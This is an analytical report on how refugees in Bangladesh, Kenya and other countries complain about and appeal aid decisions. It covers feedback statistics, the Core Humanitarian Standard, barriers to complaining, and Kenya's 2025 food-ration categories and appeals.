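UNHCR's system in Bangladesh received 70,520 inquiries, requests, complaints and comments in the first quarter of 2026. About a quarter concerned protection or registration, and UNHCR closed 97% of those and 84% of all entries. These are good figures for an operation that had lost about 30% of its staff capacity, counting partners. But UNHCR counts protection and registration together, so the total doesn't show how many people had a wrong record. UNHCR can also close an entry whether a clerk grants the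 request, such as by adding a child missing from a family's record, or refuses it.

The International Organization for Migration (IOM), a UN agency, and the Danish Refugee Council (DRC), a charity, manage 17 other camps in Cox's Bazar with more than 500,000 refugees. Their *Community Feedback & Referral Analysis* for the same three months does separate resolved referrals from unresolved ones. It counts 29,212 entries, of which staff closed 13,874 on receipt and referred the other 15,338 to whichever organisation provides the service. Of the 14,972 referrals completed in that quarter, providers resolved 15%, left 66% unresolved and never answered 19%.

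IOM and DRC treat a referral as expired if the provider does not respond within 60 days, and they count expired referrals as completed. By that count they completed nearly 99% of the quarter's entries, but providers resolved only about 2,250, or 8%. The percentages are approximate because some completed referrals may date from the previous quarter.

The most common reason for closing an entry on receipt was "Not Eligible", used for about 6,700 entries. Most of these were probably requests for goods or repairs, which made up 98% of everything the desks took in. But if a family disputes its eligibility and the worker closes the entry because the family isn't on the list, the worker has used the disputed decision to dismiss the dispute. A separate category for people who think the list is wrong would avoid this, provided that those entries go to somebody who can check.

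In Somalia, camp managers received 19,296 entries in the last quarter of 2025, and providers resolved 4% of the completed referrals and left 95% unresolved, mainly for lack of funding, according to the *Community Feedback & Referral Analysis* for that country. Complaints about wrong records wait in the same queue as thousands of requests for latrines and tarpaulins that no agency can afford to meet. Correcting a household's size takes a clerk a few minutes and needs no new grant, so agencies could separate these complaints and handle them first.

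Tickets referred from one organisation to another are the most likely to stall. In Camp 11 at Cox's Bazar, 55% of referrals expired without a response, and in Camp 8W the share rose from 23% to 53% in one quarter. The people whose referrals expired never got a refusal they could dispute. Referrals lapse after sixty days, which covers two monthly food distributions, so a family whose record omitted a child would have lost two months of that child's food by then.

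Refugees in Jordan told Holloway and colleagues about a similar gap. When an iris scan fails at a bank machine, the screen may report an incompatible eye or an insufficient balance. When one refugee raised this with the bank's manager, the manager said that it was UNHCR's problem and that the internet was weak. A member of the cash scheme told the researchers that many people come on the wrong day, before the money has arrived. That may be true, but a person at the machine can't tell an empty account from a failed scan, and the bank's staff did not settle the question.

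### The Core Humanitarian Standard

Aid organisations have a common standard, the *Core Humanitarian Standard on Quality and Accountability* (CHS Alliance, Groupe URD and Sphere, 2024), which sets out nine commitments to people in crisis. Under the fifth, people "can safely report concerns and complaints and get them addressed".

To meet that commitment, an organisation must give all groups in a community safe and accessible ways to complain. It must regularly check that people understand how to complain and how it will handle what they report, and it must manage, investigate and address complaints or refer them to somebody who can. Other commitments require organisations to communicate in languages and formats that people, including those who can't read, can easily understand, and to choose whom to support by fair and transparent criteria.

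The 2014 edition of the Core Humanitarian Standard promised people access to safe and responsive mechanisms to handle complaints. The *Comparison table CHS 2014 2024* (2024) shows that the new edition promises that organisations will address the complaint. This is an improvement, because an organisation with a busy help desk could plausibly claim to have met the old commitment even if it seldom corrected anything.

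The standard is still too general to settle a dispute over a ration. It sets no deadline, and it doesn't entitle a rejected family to learn why it was rejected or to have the decision reviewed by someone who can reverse it. An organisation could count a polite refusal as addressing the complaint. Adoption is voluntary, although an organisation must go through an objective verification before claiming compliance. CHS Alliance's *Meeting CHS Commitment 5* reports that organisations have on average scored lower on this commitment than on any other since the standard began.

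CHS Alliance's *Managing complaints best practice guide* (2023) defines a complaint as a criticism that expects a reply and asks for something to change. By that definition, the mother with the missing child is making a complaint, but a neighbour who asks for a blanket is not. Agencies that log both as "feedback" can't easily tell how well they handle complaints.

### Why people do not complain

People first need to know that a complaint channel exists. *Bangladesh bulletin* (2018) reported, a year after most of the Rohingya arrived, that a third of the people surveyed in the camps had not heard of any way to complain. Only 17% of women and 15% of men had used one. In the Central African Republic, Ground Truth Solutions (2021), a research organisation that surveys people receiving aid, found that 26% knew how to give feedback or complain, and that 36% of those who had complained got a response.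 If both figures applied to people with a wrong decision, and everyone who knew how to complain did so, about 9% would get a response.

Some newer figures are no better. Acted's *2024 annual report* (2025) puts average awareness of the French charity's complaint channel in Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan at under 50%. But in Trumanitarian's *Less of the same*, a podcast episode about Ground Truth Solutions' recent surveys, Chad stands out as a place where people feel respected and able to give feedback.

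A person who gets no reason for a decision may not realise that there is anything to complain about. The new food categories in Cox's Bazar caused confusion even though the agency had prepared people for the change. WFP (2026) reports that fewer people collected their food in early April because they were dissatisfied with the unequal amounts. Collection recovered by mid-month, after WFP had worked with the authorities and community leaders and kept explaining the system to refugees. Feedback also rose for a while. But a mother who hears only a general explanation of the categories still doesn't know why her family is in a particular one.

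Written notices exclude people who cannot read, and so do complaint boxes and forms unless somebody helps. Even a spoken complaint can be difficult, since the worker may not speak the refugee's language. Ground Truth Solutions' *What crisis affected communities need from a humanitarian reset* (2025) draws on more than 34,000 conversations in 12 countries. It concludes that aid isn't reaching the right people in sufficient amounts, and better information is one of its five main recommendations.

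Phones are more useful for making complaints in some countries than in others. Women in Somalia are about as likely as men to own one, because most of the economy runs on mobile money. In Cox's Bazar, 67% of the tickets in UNHCR's system came through desks, although the helpline is always open. In the Central African Republic, 62% of people preferred to speak to an aid worker in person. People without phones also miss the reply unless they return to the desk to ask for it.

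Making a complaint means another trip to a desk, which takes time and often costs money. Holloway and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of refugees in Jordan in which 36% needed more than half an hour to reach the bank, and close to half had to make two or more trips to withdraw their money. UNHCR describes an 18-year-old in Cox's Bazar, given the pseudonym Umme Salema, who went to a registration site several times with her three younger brothers and found every place taken. One brother has special needs, so they were slow to get there. She paid another refugee for a place in the queue, and only later learned from staff that the service was free. UNHCR has since tested letting new arrivals in five camps go to a registration site without an appointment.

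Disability makes complaining harder. Nearly 100,000 of the refugees in Bangladesh have a disability, and UNHCR says a lack of money has led it to cut the number of officers who assess them. Many people who can't come to a desk depend on relatives. In the camps run by IOM and DRC, 93% of those who gave feedback spoke for their household and only 4% for somebody else, which suggests that few people without an able-bodied relative get a neighbour to go for them. In Jordan, refugees whose eyes the scanner can't read may switch to an ordinary bank card, but interviewees said they needed a medical report first. According to a 2021 report, about 17% of recipients there were using a card or a mobile wallet, so the alternative works for those who can get it.

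### Fear, gatekeepers and proof of identity

Many people who know where to complain choose not to. Some of the refugees whom Holloway and colleagues interviewed in Jordan believed that UNHCR would cut off their aid if they reported trouble with the iris scan, and one preferred to wait two hours at the machine than report it. The study can't show how common this fear is, because its sample was small and self-selected (45 people, recruited mostly through Facebook). Still, people who depend on a monthly payment have good reason to be cautious, whether or not any agency has punished a complainant.

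Fear of the authorities or of other refugees can also stop people from complaining. UNHCR reports that fear of retaliation keeps refugees in Cox's Bazar from reporting crimes, and that 64% of survivors of gender-based violence declined legal services. These matters are far more dangerous than a ration dispute, so the figure doesn't measure how many people would leave a wrong record unreported. But the same offices often handle both, and a person who avoids an office because of one won't go there about the other.

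Aid cuts in Malawi show what can happen when a complaint has little chance of success. In November 2026, WFP limited food aid at the Dzaleka camp to the 35,000 refugees it considered most vulnerable, out of more than 65,000, according to Xinhua's *Aid funding crisis leaves Malawi refugees facing hunger* (2026). Those who kept their aid get $8 a month, half of what they need for food. Refugees protested, and police patrolling the camp the day before the distribution said people had thrown stones at them. The police arrested three men. WFP chose the 35,000 after consulting UNHCR, the government and refugee representatives, and the selection may have been as fair as the budget allowed. But a family that WFP left out by mistake now has to make its case in a camp patrolled by police, alongside some 30,000 other people who also lost food aid.

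Some people have stopped expecting anything. In *Listening is not enough*, a woman in Les Cayes, Haiti, said "The only right we have is to receive" and that people knew nothing about what those in charge of aid were doing.

The person who takes a complaint sometimes has a stake in it. In the 2018 survey of the Rohingya camps, 72% of the women and 86% of the men who had complained did so to a *majhi*, a refugee who leads a block of the camp. Majhis are nearby and speak the language, and 65% of complainants were satisfied with the response. But it is hard to complain about favouritism to a majhi who influences who receives aid. Officials have a similar power over newcomers. UNHCR found in early 2026 that the Camps-in-Charge were taking different approaches to the biometric identification of new arrivals, which delayed aid for some of them. UNHCR could only raise this with the government commissioner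 responsible for refugees.

The last barrier is that staff require proof of identity before they will correct a record. In Bangladesh, refugees who lose their documents can't file an ordinary police report, because the police require identification. If the dispute is over a failed scan, staff may not believe the person at all. Holloway and colleagues cite several studies in which agencies typically suspected fraud before they questioned the equipment. The Engine Room and Oxfam add that automation often leaves people unable to contest a biometric system's decision. Other proof, such as a neighbour's word, helps only if the agency has told desk staff they may accept it.

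### Channels for people who cannot read

The evidence is most encouraging for voice lines. In *Who gets heard?*, Amulo, Gelle and colleagues (2026) describe a toll-free line that their own organisation, the charity Action Against Hunger, runs in Somalia, staffed by women who speak several languages. They interviewed 105 people who had called in early 2025. Of these, 69% had no formal education, 81% lived in camps for people displaced inside the country, and nearly three-quarters had called more than once.

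The phone line reaches people who do not speak up in public. About 41% of those interviewed never spoke at community meetings, and 86% of that group were women. That is more than half of the women interviewed, compared with about 15% of the men. Men called about half as often as women between January and October 2024, partly because they were away working and partly because men there are reluctant to seek help formally. An agency that relied only on meetings would therefore tend to miss women, while one that relied only on a phone line would tend to miss men.

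The study covered only callers who agreed to an interview, so it could not include people who had no phone or did not know the line existed. Most callers were not disputing a decision. They wanted cash, water or hygiene kits, or rang to say that aid had arrived. The line has still led to changes. When callers complained in August 2024 that water trucked to their community was salty, the supplier agreed to compensate them, and Action Against Hunger now specifies the recommended water source in its contracts.

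Spoken explanations can also prevent complaints. Callers in Somalia often asked why they had received no money after registering, so Action Against Hunger began to explain at registration what checks would follow and how long they would take. Such complaints and inquiries fell by 84% between 2024 and 2025. A similar explanation when an agency removes someone from a list would cost very little, but it would have to give the reason for that person's removal as well as describe the process.

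Audio messages can reach many people. UNHCR reached 69,262 refugees in Cox's Bazar with recordings and discussions during a campaign against drowning, according to its *Operational Update* (2025). Similar recordings could explain where to go if a scan fails or a child is missing from the list. A poster at the distribution point could do the same with pictures of a failed fingerprint scan and the desk to go to. But a family can't learn from either which of its own details the agency has wrong.

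Mobile teams go to people who can't come to a desk. In early 2026, IOM and DRC had 43 mobile teams, which took in 27% of all feedback, up five percentage points from the baseline. They describe these teams and their information hubs as a way to include people with disabilities. A worker who visits a family's shelter can also see things a clerk at a desk can't, such as the third child.

Legal workers can supply the proof that a registration clerk asks for. UNHCR's partners BLAST and BRAC, two Bangladeshi organisations, gave legal help to more than 12,000 refugees in the first quarter of 2026. Through this work, 2,276 refugees obtained marriage certificates and 94 divorce certificates, which they can use to register a family or settle custody of a child. When a family's record is wrong because a document is missing, this help may be more useful than a better complaint form.

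An AI voice assistant could take a spoken complaint at any hour, open a ticket in the right category and later read out its progress. This would remove several obstacles for someone who can't read, including the need to find a sympathetic clerk. But speech recognition tends to be weakest in languages with few training recordings, including many that refugees speak, and a misheard name could create the very error the caller wants to correct. The assistant would also have to establish who is calling before reading out a family's details, so people whose identity is disputed would still need help from a person.

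The larger difficulty is that agencies in Cox's Bazar already receive more complaints than they can handle. UNHCR's closure rate fell to 84%, which it attributes to a higher caseload after it strengthened its desks and helpline. An assistant that makes complaining easier will lengthen the queue unless the agency also hires more people who can edit records. A small agency might do better to spend the money on another registration clerk.

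### What a low number of complaints means

Agencies sometimes take a quiet complaint channel as a sign that a programme is working. It is weak evidence, because the number of complaints depends on how many mistakes there are and also on how many of the people affected know where to go, dare to go and get a worker to log the case:

complaints = wrong decisions × share who know how to complain × share of those who do so and get a ticket

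The next table applies this to two invented camps.

| | Camp A | Camp B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share who know how to complain | 25% | 80% |
| Share of those who complain and get a ticket | 20% | 50% |
| Complaints | 50 | 80 |

Camp B has a fifth as many mistakes as the other camp but 60% more complaints, so a manager who compared only complaints would send help to the wrong camp.

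Even a complete absence of complaints is weak evidence that an agency is making few mistakes. If each wrongly refused household has a 2% chance of complaining, independently of the others, the chance that none of 100 such households complains is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. In practice it would be higher, because the barriers usually affect everyone in a place at once. If nobody in a camp has heard of the hotline, nobody will call it, however many mistakes the agency makes.

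Complaint numbers at several organisations changed for reasons unrelated to mistakes. Acted held focus groups in Central Asia to encourage people to use its complaints channel, and complaints rose from 56 in 2023 to 121 in 2024. Over the same period, complaints to DanChurchAid, a Danish charity, fell by a third, from 6,466 to 4,312. Its *Annual complaint report 2024* (2025) attributes this mainly to the charity reducing its staff and operations in Syria. In Cox's Bazar, complaints and feedback to UNHCR about physical safety fell by half in early 2026, partly because UNHCR had handed case management in nine camps to IOM or DRC. Serious security incidents rose over the same months.

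UNHCR's total in Bangladesh also dropped, from an average of about 28,600 tickets a month in the first seven months of 2025 to about 23,500 a month in early 2026, while the refugee population grew. The staff cuts do not clearly explain this drop. The July to September 2025 edition of IOM and DRC's *Community Feedback & Referral Analysis* lists 117 people collecting feedback in their camps and the early 2026 edition lists only 31, yet entries in the later quarter were just 5% below the baseline. Thirty-one people could hardly have run 46 hubs and 43 mobile teams, so the two editions may count staff differently.

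Two channels in the same country can also record very different totals. UNHCR (2025) logged 1,647 feedback cases in 24 districts of Somalia between July and September 2025, while camp managers there logged 21,056 entries. The two systems cover different places and people, and neither total measures how many aid decisions in Somalia were wrong.

The people who do complain are also unrepresentative. They are likely to have a phone or live near a complaints desk, and to be less afraid than their neighbours. If fingerprint scanners mostly fail old people with worn fingerprints, and old people seldom come to the desk, the agency will receive few complaints about the scanners and may conclude that the main problem lies elsewhere. An agency that uses complaints to decide what to fix will tend to fix the problems of people who could already complain.

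Counting complaints misses wrongly refused households that never complain. To get a better measure, an agency could visit 400 households picked at random from those it has refused and check whether each refusal was right. The visits would cost $10,000 at the $25 each that the Lebanon study assumed. If 10% of these refusals were wrong, the rate among all refused households would probably be between 7% and 13%. The visitors could also ask each wrongly refused household whether it had complained and, if not, why.

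## Appeals against aid categories in Kenya's refugee camps

No agency has published a check of this kind for Kenya. In August 2025, after WFP began sorting refugee households there into four categories of need, it gave no food to about 230,000 refugees. Refugees could ask for a higher category, and the agencies received more than 12,000 complaints. The agencies do not appear to have published how many complaints succeeded or how long they took to answer, so most of the evidence about the results comes from refugees, reporters and a few researchers.

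### A smaller budget and four categories

Kenya hosts about 830,000 refugees, and more than 700,000 of them live in the Dadaab and Kakuma camps and in Kalobeyei, a settlement near Kakuma. Until 2025, WFP gave every family there the same ration per person. American aid collapsed that year. The United States had paid for about 70% of WFP's work in Kakuma, according to Development and Cooperation's *Ending up in the last category means no food at all*. WFP cut the ration from 60% of a full food basket in January to 40% in February and 32% in June, the lowest it had ever given refugees in Kenya. It also stopped the monthly cash transfer that came with the food.

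By then, WFP had designed a different system with UNHCR and Kenya's Department of Refugee Services. Under "differentiated assistance", a household's category determines its ration. According to WFP's *Kenya Country Brief September 2025* (2025), the original plan gave 60%, 40% and 20% of the basket to Categories 1, 2 and 3, and nothing to Category 4. But by June WFP expected its contributions for the year to fall by more than 65%, so it decided to feed only Categories 1 and 2 from August, with smaller rations than planned.

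| Category | Who belongs in it | Share of households | Aug–Sept 2025 | Oct–Nov 2025 | Dec 2025 | 2026, to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly vulnerable, such as households headed by a child or a disabled person | 29% | 40% | 55% | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | Limited ability to meet basic needs | 40% | 20% | 35% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | Partially self-reliant, with at least one member working | 16% | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
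| 4 | Self-reliant, such as traders and business owners | 4% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | Not yet categorised | 11% | 0 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The rations are percentages of the full basket. The shares of refugees that Development and Cooperation gives for Kakuma probably describe all three sites, because the first two add up to 69%, the proportion WFP fed across the whole operation in August. WFP gives the number fed as 512,887 in *Kenya Country Brief August 2025* (2025).

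More than a third of the people who got no food therefore had no category, so they had no decision to appeal. The original plan would have ended food aid for the 4% of households in Category 4, and the funding cuts extended this to Category 3. A family that told a surveyor about a small income in April could not have known that the answer might end its food aid in August.

The June forecast proved too pessimistic. Contributions for the whole year were 35% below those of 2024, according to WFP's *Kenya Annual Country Report 2025*, and most of the money arrived in the second half. By then, Category 3 households had gone two months without aid.

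### The registry and its three totals

The categories draw on Kenya's Enhanced Single Registry, a government database for social programmes. Government teams collected data from refugee households for it in April 2025, with help from WFP, UNHCR and the International Labour Organization. WFP has given three different totals for this exercise:

- 138,056 households and 828,331 people, in *Kenya Country Brief, May 2025* (2025)
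- 102,177 households and 510,885 people, in *Kenya Country Brief June 2025* (2025)
- 739,000 people, in the annual report

The June total is exactly five people per household, and the May total is five people short of exactly six per household. Real families do not average out to whole numbers, so WFP probably counted the households and multiplied by an assumed size. The May total is larger than the population of the camps where the exercise took place, though close to the number of refugees in all of Kenya. The 739,000 matches the number of refugees WFP fed during 2025, which suggests that it came from ration lists or from a later transfer of existing records into the registry. The May brief dates the exercise to April 2024, apparently by mistake.

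The difference matters to anyone whose category is missing or wrong. If the June total is right, about 200,000 people in the camps had no entry in the registry when WFP used it to sort households, whereas the annual report would mean that hardly anyone was missing.

WFP and UNHCR used the registry to "refine" categories they had begun to assign earlier. According to WFP's *Kenya Country Brief February 2025* (2025), staff were already telling Category 1 households about their status that month, while partner organisations gathered data to identify the self-reliant. WFP describes the data as demographic and socioeconomic, but its briefs do not give the questions, weights or cut-offs. It is therefore unclear whether a formula scored each household, as in Lebanon, or staff applied a list of rules.

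In MacDonald's *Examining the Link between Aid, Integration, and Support for Refugees* (2025), 18 refugee leaders in Kakuma and Kalobeyei described the rollout in September and October 2025. They said many households in Category 3 had declined the first assessment because they feared it would force Kenyan citizenship on them under the Shirika Plan, the government's programme to turn the camps into ordinary settlements. If WFP put households with little data into Category 3 by default, it treated their refusal as a sign that they could partly feed themselves. By early October WFP was running a second survey to address misclassification, especially in Category 3, and more people were taking part. The survey's results do not seem to be public.

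WFP also helped the Department of Refugee Services remove 28,000 inaccurate records, including duplicates and records with incomplete biometrics. Some of the incomplete records may have belonged to people whose fingerprints a scanner could not read, but WFP does not say how many, or whether anyone told them about the removal.

### What households heard

WFP planned to tell households their categories in July, a few weeks before the first distribution under the new rules. It used text messages, town halls, radio, posters, WhatsApp, travelling caravans and drama, and staffed help desks in the camps. In its monitoring for 2025, 79% of respondents knew how to contact WFP, but only 50% felt adequately informed. Respondents cited language barriers and low literacy.

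Dominic Longolol, a South Sudanese refugee in Kakuma, said that "no one explained the criteria" (Nakuwa, 2025, *Reduced Rations*). Longolol worked as an interpreter for the Kenya Red Cross until budget cuts ended the job, and the family was in Category 4. It now lives on the ration of Longolol's mother, who is in Category 2. If the category reflects the old salary, someone could correct it by updating one entry, but Longolol would first have to learn that the salary was the reason.

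Lucy Peter's case is harder. She runs a small shop in the camp, has four children to support alone, and is also in Category 4. Her record may be accurate, since she does own a business. But her customers have no money, and some never repay the food she gives them on credit. To help her, a reviewer would have to look at what the shop earns.

### Asking for a different category

WFP, UNHCR and the Department of Refugee Services jointly run the appeal system, called the Joint Recourse Mechanism. Recourse teams in Dadaab and Kakuma began receiving requests in February 2025, and WFP and UNHCR trained 102 staff of the department and its partners to handle them. WFP also had eight camp help desks, a free hotline, an email address and a text-message number, though it handed the help desks to partner organisations in the last quarter of the year to save money.

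The public accounts omit most of what an appellant would need to know, including any deadline for appealing, what evidence is acceptable and any time limit for an answer. They also leave out who makes the final decision and whether that person can look beyond the registry data.

Yahya, a refugee and postgraduate student who has lived in Kakuma for more than a decade, accepts that complaint channels exist but says that in practice refugees have no structured, accessible or timely way to appeal. Yahya, who is affected by the new system, says it was difficult to file a complaint without a job or any income.

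James Ayuen, a blind community leader in Kalobeyei with a family of 18, had helped explain the categories to other refugees, using himself as an example of someone who belonged in Category 1. WFP's system put him in Category 3, although his disability should have been easy to verify. He tried to get his own category and those of several other people revised, but had received no answer when he spoke to a reporter for Nation's *Facing tough choices, some refugees at Kakuma opt back home*. He seems unusual in having complained at all, because people with disabilities submitted less than 1% of the cases in WFP's general feedback system in 2025.

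WFP reported in August that the recourse mechanism had moved some households into higher categories, but did not say how many. It planned an extra distribution for them in September. Nation's *Refugees in Kakuma document hunger, survival as aid cuts bite* reports that Jemo Emot, a refugee who films life in the camps for TikTok, said in late August that there had been no corrections even after a long wait. He was probably right about the people he knew, but wrong about the camps as a whole.

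According to WFP's food statistics, it distributed 318 tonnes of food in all of Kenya that September. A two-month Category 2 ration weighs roughly 5.7kg per person, based on the quantities MacDonald lists, so 318 tonnes would have fed about 56,000 people. Some of the food presumably went to school meals and malnourished children. If the extra distribution took place as planned, successful appeals had therefore probably raised the food rations of well under 56,000 people by then, or less than 8% of the camps' population.

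The number of people receiving aid also suggests that appeals did not bring many people into the system from Category 4 or from the uncategorised. In *Kenya Country Brief October 2025* (2025), WFP reports that it reached 624,630 refugees under the new system, about 112,000 more than in August. Category 3 began to receive cash around then, which would by itself account for an increase of that size. Appeals may still have moved families from Category 3 to 2 or from 2 to 1.

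WFP closed 99% of the 19,654 cases in its general feedback system in 2025, but it is unclear how many were appeals or how many of those succeeded.

### Protests and departures

Refugees had demonstrated in March 2025 over food, water and the Shirika Plan. On 28 July, days before the new rations began, a protest in Kalobeyei turned violent. The camp manager told Nation that five people were injured and that protesters damaged storage tents at WFP's compound. Police used tear gas and rubber bullets. Three researchers who interviewed refugees in Kakuma write that police killed at least two people in protests over the new system. Yahya calls the number of deaths unconfirmed and writes that schools and agencies closed for a time and that the authorities imposed a curfew for some weeks.

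The system went ahead after talks between the agencies and refugee leaders. By the autumn, the leaders MacDonald interviewed said the heavy police presence at distributions kept anyone from protesting. They described the police reservists as brutal and corrupt, and said the reservists often demanded bribes. Anyone who wanted to dispute a ration at the distribution point would have had to do so in front of them.

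Other refugees left Kenya. *Kenya Key Message Update September 2025* (2025), by the famine-monitoring network FEWS NET, reports that up to 220 people a day returned to South Sudan in August. Fiola, a 21-year-old from a Category 3 household of 11, told Emot that the family had sold its belongings to pay for the bus and would not come back. Slow appeals do not help such families. South Sudanese refugees who leave can return to Kenya without applying for refugee status again, but Somalis cannot.

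MacDonald found some hope in the camps after WFP restored cash to Category 3 at the end of September. WFP attributed the restoration to new donor money, and neither protests nor appeals had directly caused it. Everyone in the category received the cash, whether or not they had complained.

### Appeals in Uganda, Rwanda and Mauritania

UNHCR and WFP have published better figures for other countries in the country examples that accompany their *Technical Brief on UNHCR-WFP Joint Appeals Processes* (2024). The agencies had divided refugees in each country into categories, and they give the number of appellants as a percentage of the households outside the neediest category.

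| | Uganda, 2022–23 | Rwanda, from 2021 | Mauritania, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 27,039 in four months | 1,926 in six months | 3,435 in three weeks |
| Share of these households that appealed | 23% | 16% | 41% |
| Successful appeals | Not published | 71% | 60% |
| Share of these households that moved up | Not published | 11% | 25% |
| Criteria that refugees could see | Summary only | All | Summary only |
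| Answers before aid changed | No | No | Yes |

Assuming one complaint per household, 12,000 complaints in Kenya would represent 12% to 17% of the households outside Category 1, depending on which of WFP's two household counts is right. That share is similar to Rwanda's. If Kenyan appellants had succeeded as often as those in Rwanda or Mauritania, between 7,000 and 8,500 households would have moved up. This is only a guess, since some complaints may not have been appeals.

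Most appeals in Rwanda and Mauritania were justified, and the usual remedy was to update the registration data, for example by adding a birth or a disability. The agencies note that some of the Rwandan appeals arose from mistakes in the first distribution lists. These success rates don't cover households that never appealed, but an agency that finds six or seven appeals in ten justified should expect to find further errors among those households.

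Publishing the criteria may also reduce unnecessary appeals. Rwanda published all of its criteria and had the lowest share of appellants. UNHCR and WFP argue that publication lets people judge for themselves whether they qualify. Uganda and Mauritania withheld the details, partly because they feared that people would tailor their answers. Three countries are too few to confirm this effect, especially as Mauritania invited appeals before anyone had lost food and accepted them for only three weeks.

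Uganda recruited about 50 extra staff, mainly to handle cases, and the planners assumed that each could process four or five appeals a day. At that rate, clearing 27,039 appeals would have taken five to seven months, and more appeals would have arrived in the meantime. The agencies hired the data manager late, had no reliable funding for the caseworkers, and admit that the process ran into major difficulties. At the rate assumed in Uganda, the 102 trained staff in Kenya could have dealt with 12,000 appeals in five or six weeks, but only if they had no other work.

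In their *Technical Brief on UNHCR-WFP Joint Appeals Processes for Targeted Assistance* (2024), UNHCR and WFP say they should, as far as possible, receive and answer appeals before they change anyone's aid. If they run out of time, they should consider leaving a household's aid unchanged until they have answered its appeal. They should also keep accepting appeals, because a breadwinner may have an accident a month after the survey.

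In Kenya, households that won their appeals had to wait for an extra distribution in September, so their aid was cut before they got an answer. Telling people in July was probably not enough to prevent this. In Rwanda, the number of appeals jumped after the first distribution, when families saw how much less they were getting.

In all of these countries, appeals mainly helped households whose data was wrong, not households in need whose data was correct but did not meet the criteria. In Lebanon, according to the brief, UNHCR and WFP set up a mechanism to learn from appeals and add criteria for people the formula missed. By November 2024 they had done little of this and were still judging appellants on registration data that nobody had checked was up to date.

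Another option would be to visit the household and consider more than the criteria. The UNHCR and WFP team that supports this work knew of no joint appeals process that did so. It advises against letting refugees request these visits, because too many would, and suggests that field staff and community representatives propose households instead. That makes sense with a small staff, but Lucy Peter, whose shop earns almost nothing, would then depend on a staff member or representative noticing her.

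### The argument for giving everyone the same

Madison Bakewell, Vittorio Bruni and Olivier Sterck, who have studied Kakuma for nine years, made the most direct criticism of the Kenyan system in The New Humanitarian, arguing that it should not exist. Oxford's Refugee Studies Centre introduces the article on its website, and allAfrica reprints it as *Why It's a Bad Idea to Triage Refugee Food Aid*.

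The case for equal rations rests on the difference between two targeting errors. Giving food to a household that could have managed without it wastes little in Kakuma, because almost everybody there is poor and people expect better-off families to share. Leaving out a household that needs food can be disastrous, since it may lose all its aid. An equal ration guarantees every registered family some food, and it needs no surveys, categories or appeals, all of which cost money that could buy food.

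None of the refugees the researchers interviewed, in any category, wanted the new system. Louise, a single mother with young children and no income, was in Category 3. Some parents had considered suicide in the hope that the agencies would then reclassify their children. Shopkeepers who had relied on customers' WFP cash lost their trade, and refugees could no longer use their aid cards as security for credit. Amina, who has two children, told the researchers, "Let everyone get the same, even if it's just a spoonful."

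WFP and the Kenyan government have defended the system in the press. WFP's head of communications in Kenya told Nation that the system directs limited resources to the most vulnerable, such as young children, pregnant women and people with disabilities. The camp manager said that donors require aid to be based on need and that not everyone has the same needs. UNHCR and WFP concede in their guidance that no method identifies everyone in need, and they rely on appeals to find those who are missed.

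In August 2025, 29 of every 100 households were in Category 1 and received 40% of a full ration, while 40 were in Category 2 and received 20%. If all households were the same size, dividing this food equally among all 100 would have given each 19.6% of a full ration, almost exactly what Category 2 received. The calculation is (29 × 40 + 40 × 20) ÷ 100.

Compared with equal shares, the categories therefore left the ration unchanged for the 40% of households in the middle, doubled it for the 29% at the top and removed it for the other 31%. Equal shares would have given everyone $4 a month, while the categories gave some people $8, some $4 and some nothing. A full ration was worth about $20 per person a month, so neither system would have fed anyone properly.

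Whether doubling the top ration was justified depends on how different the households were, and the evidence on that is mixed. In August 2025, WFP found that virtually all households in Kakuma and Kalobeyei were resorting to extreme measures such as selling essential belongings for food, which supports Bakewell and colleagues. But in *Kenya Country Brief February 2026* (2026), WFP reports that 60% of refugees were in crisis-level hunger or worse. Some of the other 40% were presumably coping only because of the food they received, while others may well have had enough income to do without it.

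MacDonald's interviewees said that households in Categories 1 and 2 were passing food and cash to neighbours in Categories 3 and 4. This kept some excluded families from starving, but the people WFP had singled out for extra food did not get to eat all of it. Bakewell and colleagues found that sharing was becoming rarer because families had less to give and feared revealing their category.

For August 2025, equal rations look like a better choice than categories, because WFP had unreliable data, had not categorised one household in nine, and was taking away some people's entire ration. The case for categories would be stronger if WFP had first corrected the data and then used the originally planned rations, under which only the self-reliant would have got nothing.

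The objection that appeals cost too much is weaker. At the Lebanon study's price of $25 per home visit, examining 12,000 complaints would cost $300,000, about the value of three days of the food aid that WFP gave refugees in August 2025. Resurveying every household each year would cost much more.

### Appeals and a fixed budget

Successful appeals do not give WFP more food to distribute. If WFP has 1,960 points to distribute and ten excluded households win a place in Category 2, it needs 2,160 points. It can cut everyone's ration by 9%, remove ten other households, or find more money. In the first two cases, the households that lose out will probably never learn why.

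UNHCR and WFP's summary for managers, *UNHCR-WFP Joint Appeals Processes for Targeted Assistance*, tells country offices to set aside a "resource buffer" for successful appellants before the new system starts. WFP must have found some food for the households it reclassified in Kenya, but it has not said whether it had planned such a reserve or how large it was.

The results from Rwanda and Mauritania give an idea of the size. Of the 100 households, 71 were outside Category 1. Suppose each household that wins its appeal moves up one category, gaining 20 points.

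| Success as in | Households that move up | Extra food needed | Share of the August total | Rations without a buffer (Categories 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda (11%) | 8 | 160 points | 8% | 37% and 18% |
| Mauritania (25%) | 18 | 360 points | 18% | 34% and 17% |

A buffer also means a slightly smaller ration for everyone at first, because the agency has to hold back food from the first distribution. It can hand out whatever remains once the appeals are over. This is still better than the alternatives, since the agency can announce the lower ration in advance and no family loses its place because another won its appeal.

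Keeping people's aid unchanged until they get an answer also costs money. If all 12,000 complaints had come from families of five who would otherwise have got nothing, giving each person a $4 ration while they waited would have cost $240,000 a month, about 8% of the food aid. Every excluded household might then appeal just to keep its ration. In the example of 100 households, that would add 620 points, nearly a third, and largely undo the cut. An agency could limit this by promising quick answers, since a baseless appeal would then gain a family only a few weeks of food.

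Under a fixed budget, the effect of a successful appeal depends on how much families differ in hunger, a question on which Bakewell and colleagues disagree with WFP. If the family that moves up is hungrier than the families that lose food as a result, the food does more good than before. If they are all about equally hungry, the appeal only changes which of them goes without. The appeal may still be worthwhile, because a blind man whose category contradicts the published description deserves a correction whether or not the food does more good overall. But even a perfect appeals system would have left the camps with a fifth of the food they needed in August 2025.

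### What changed in 2026

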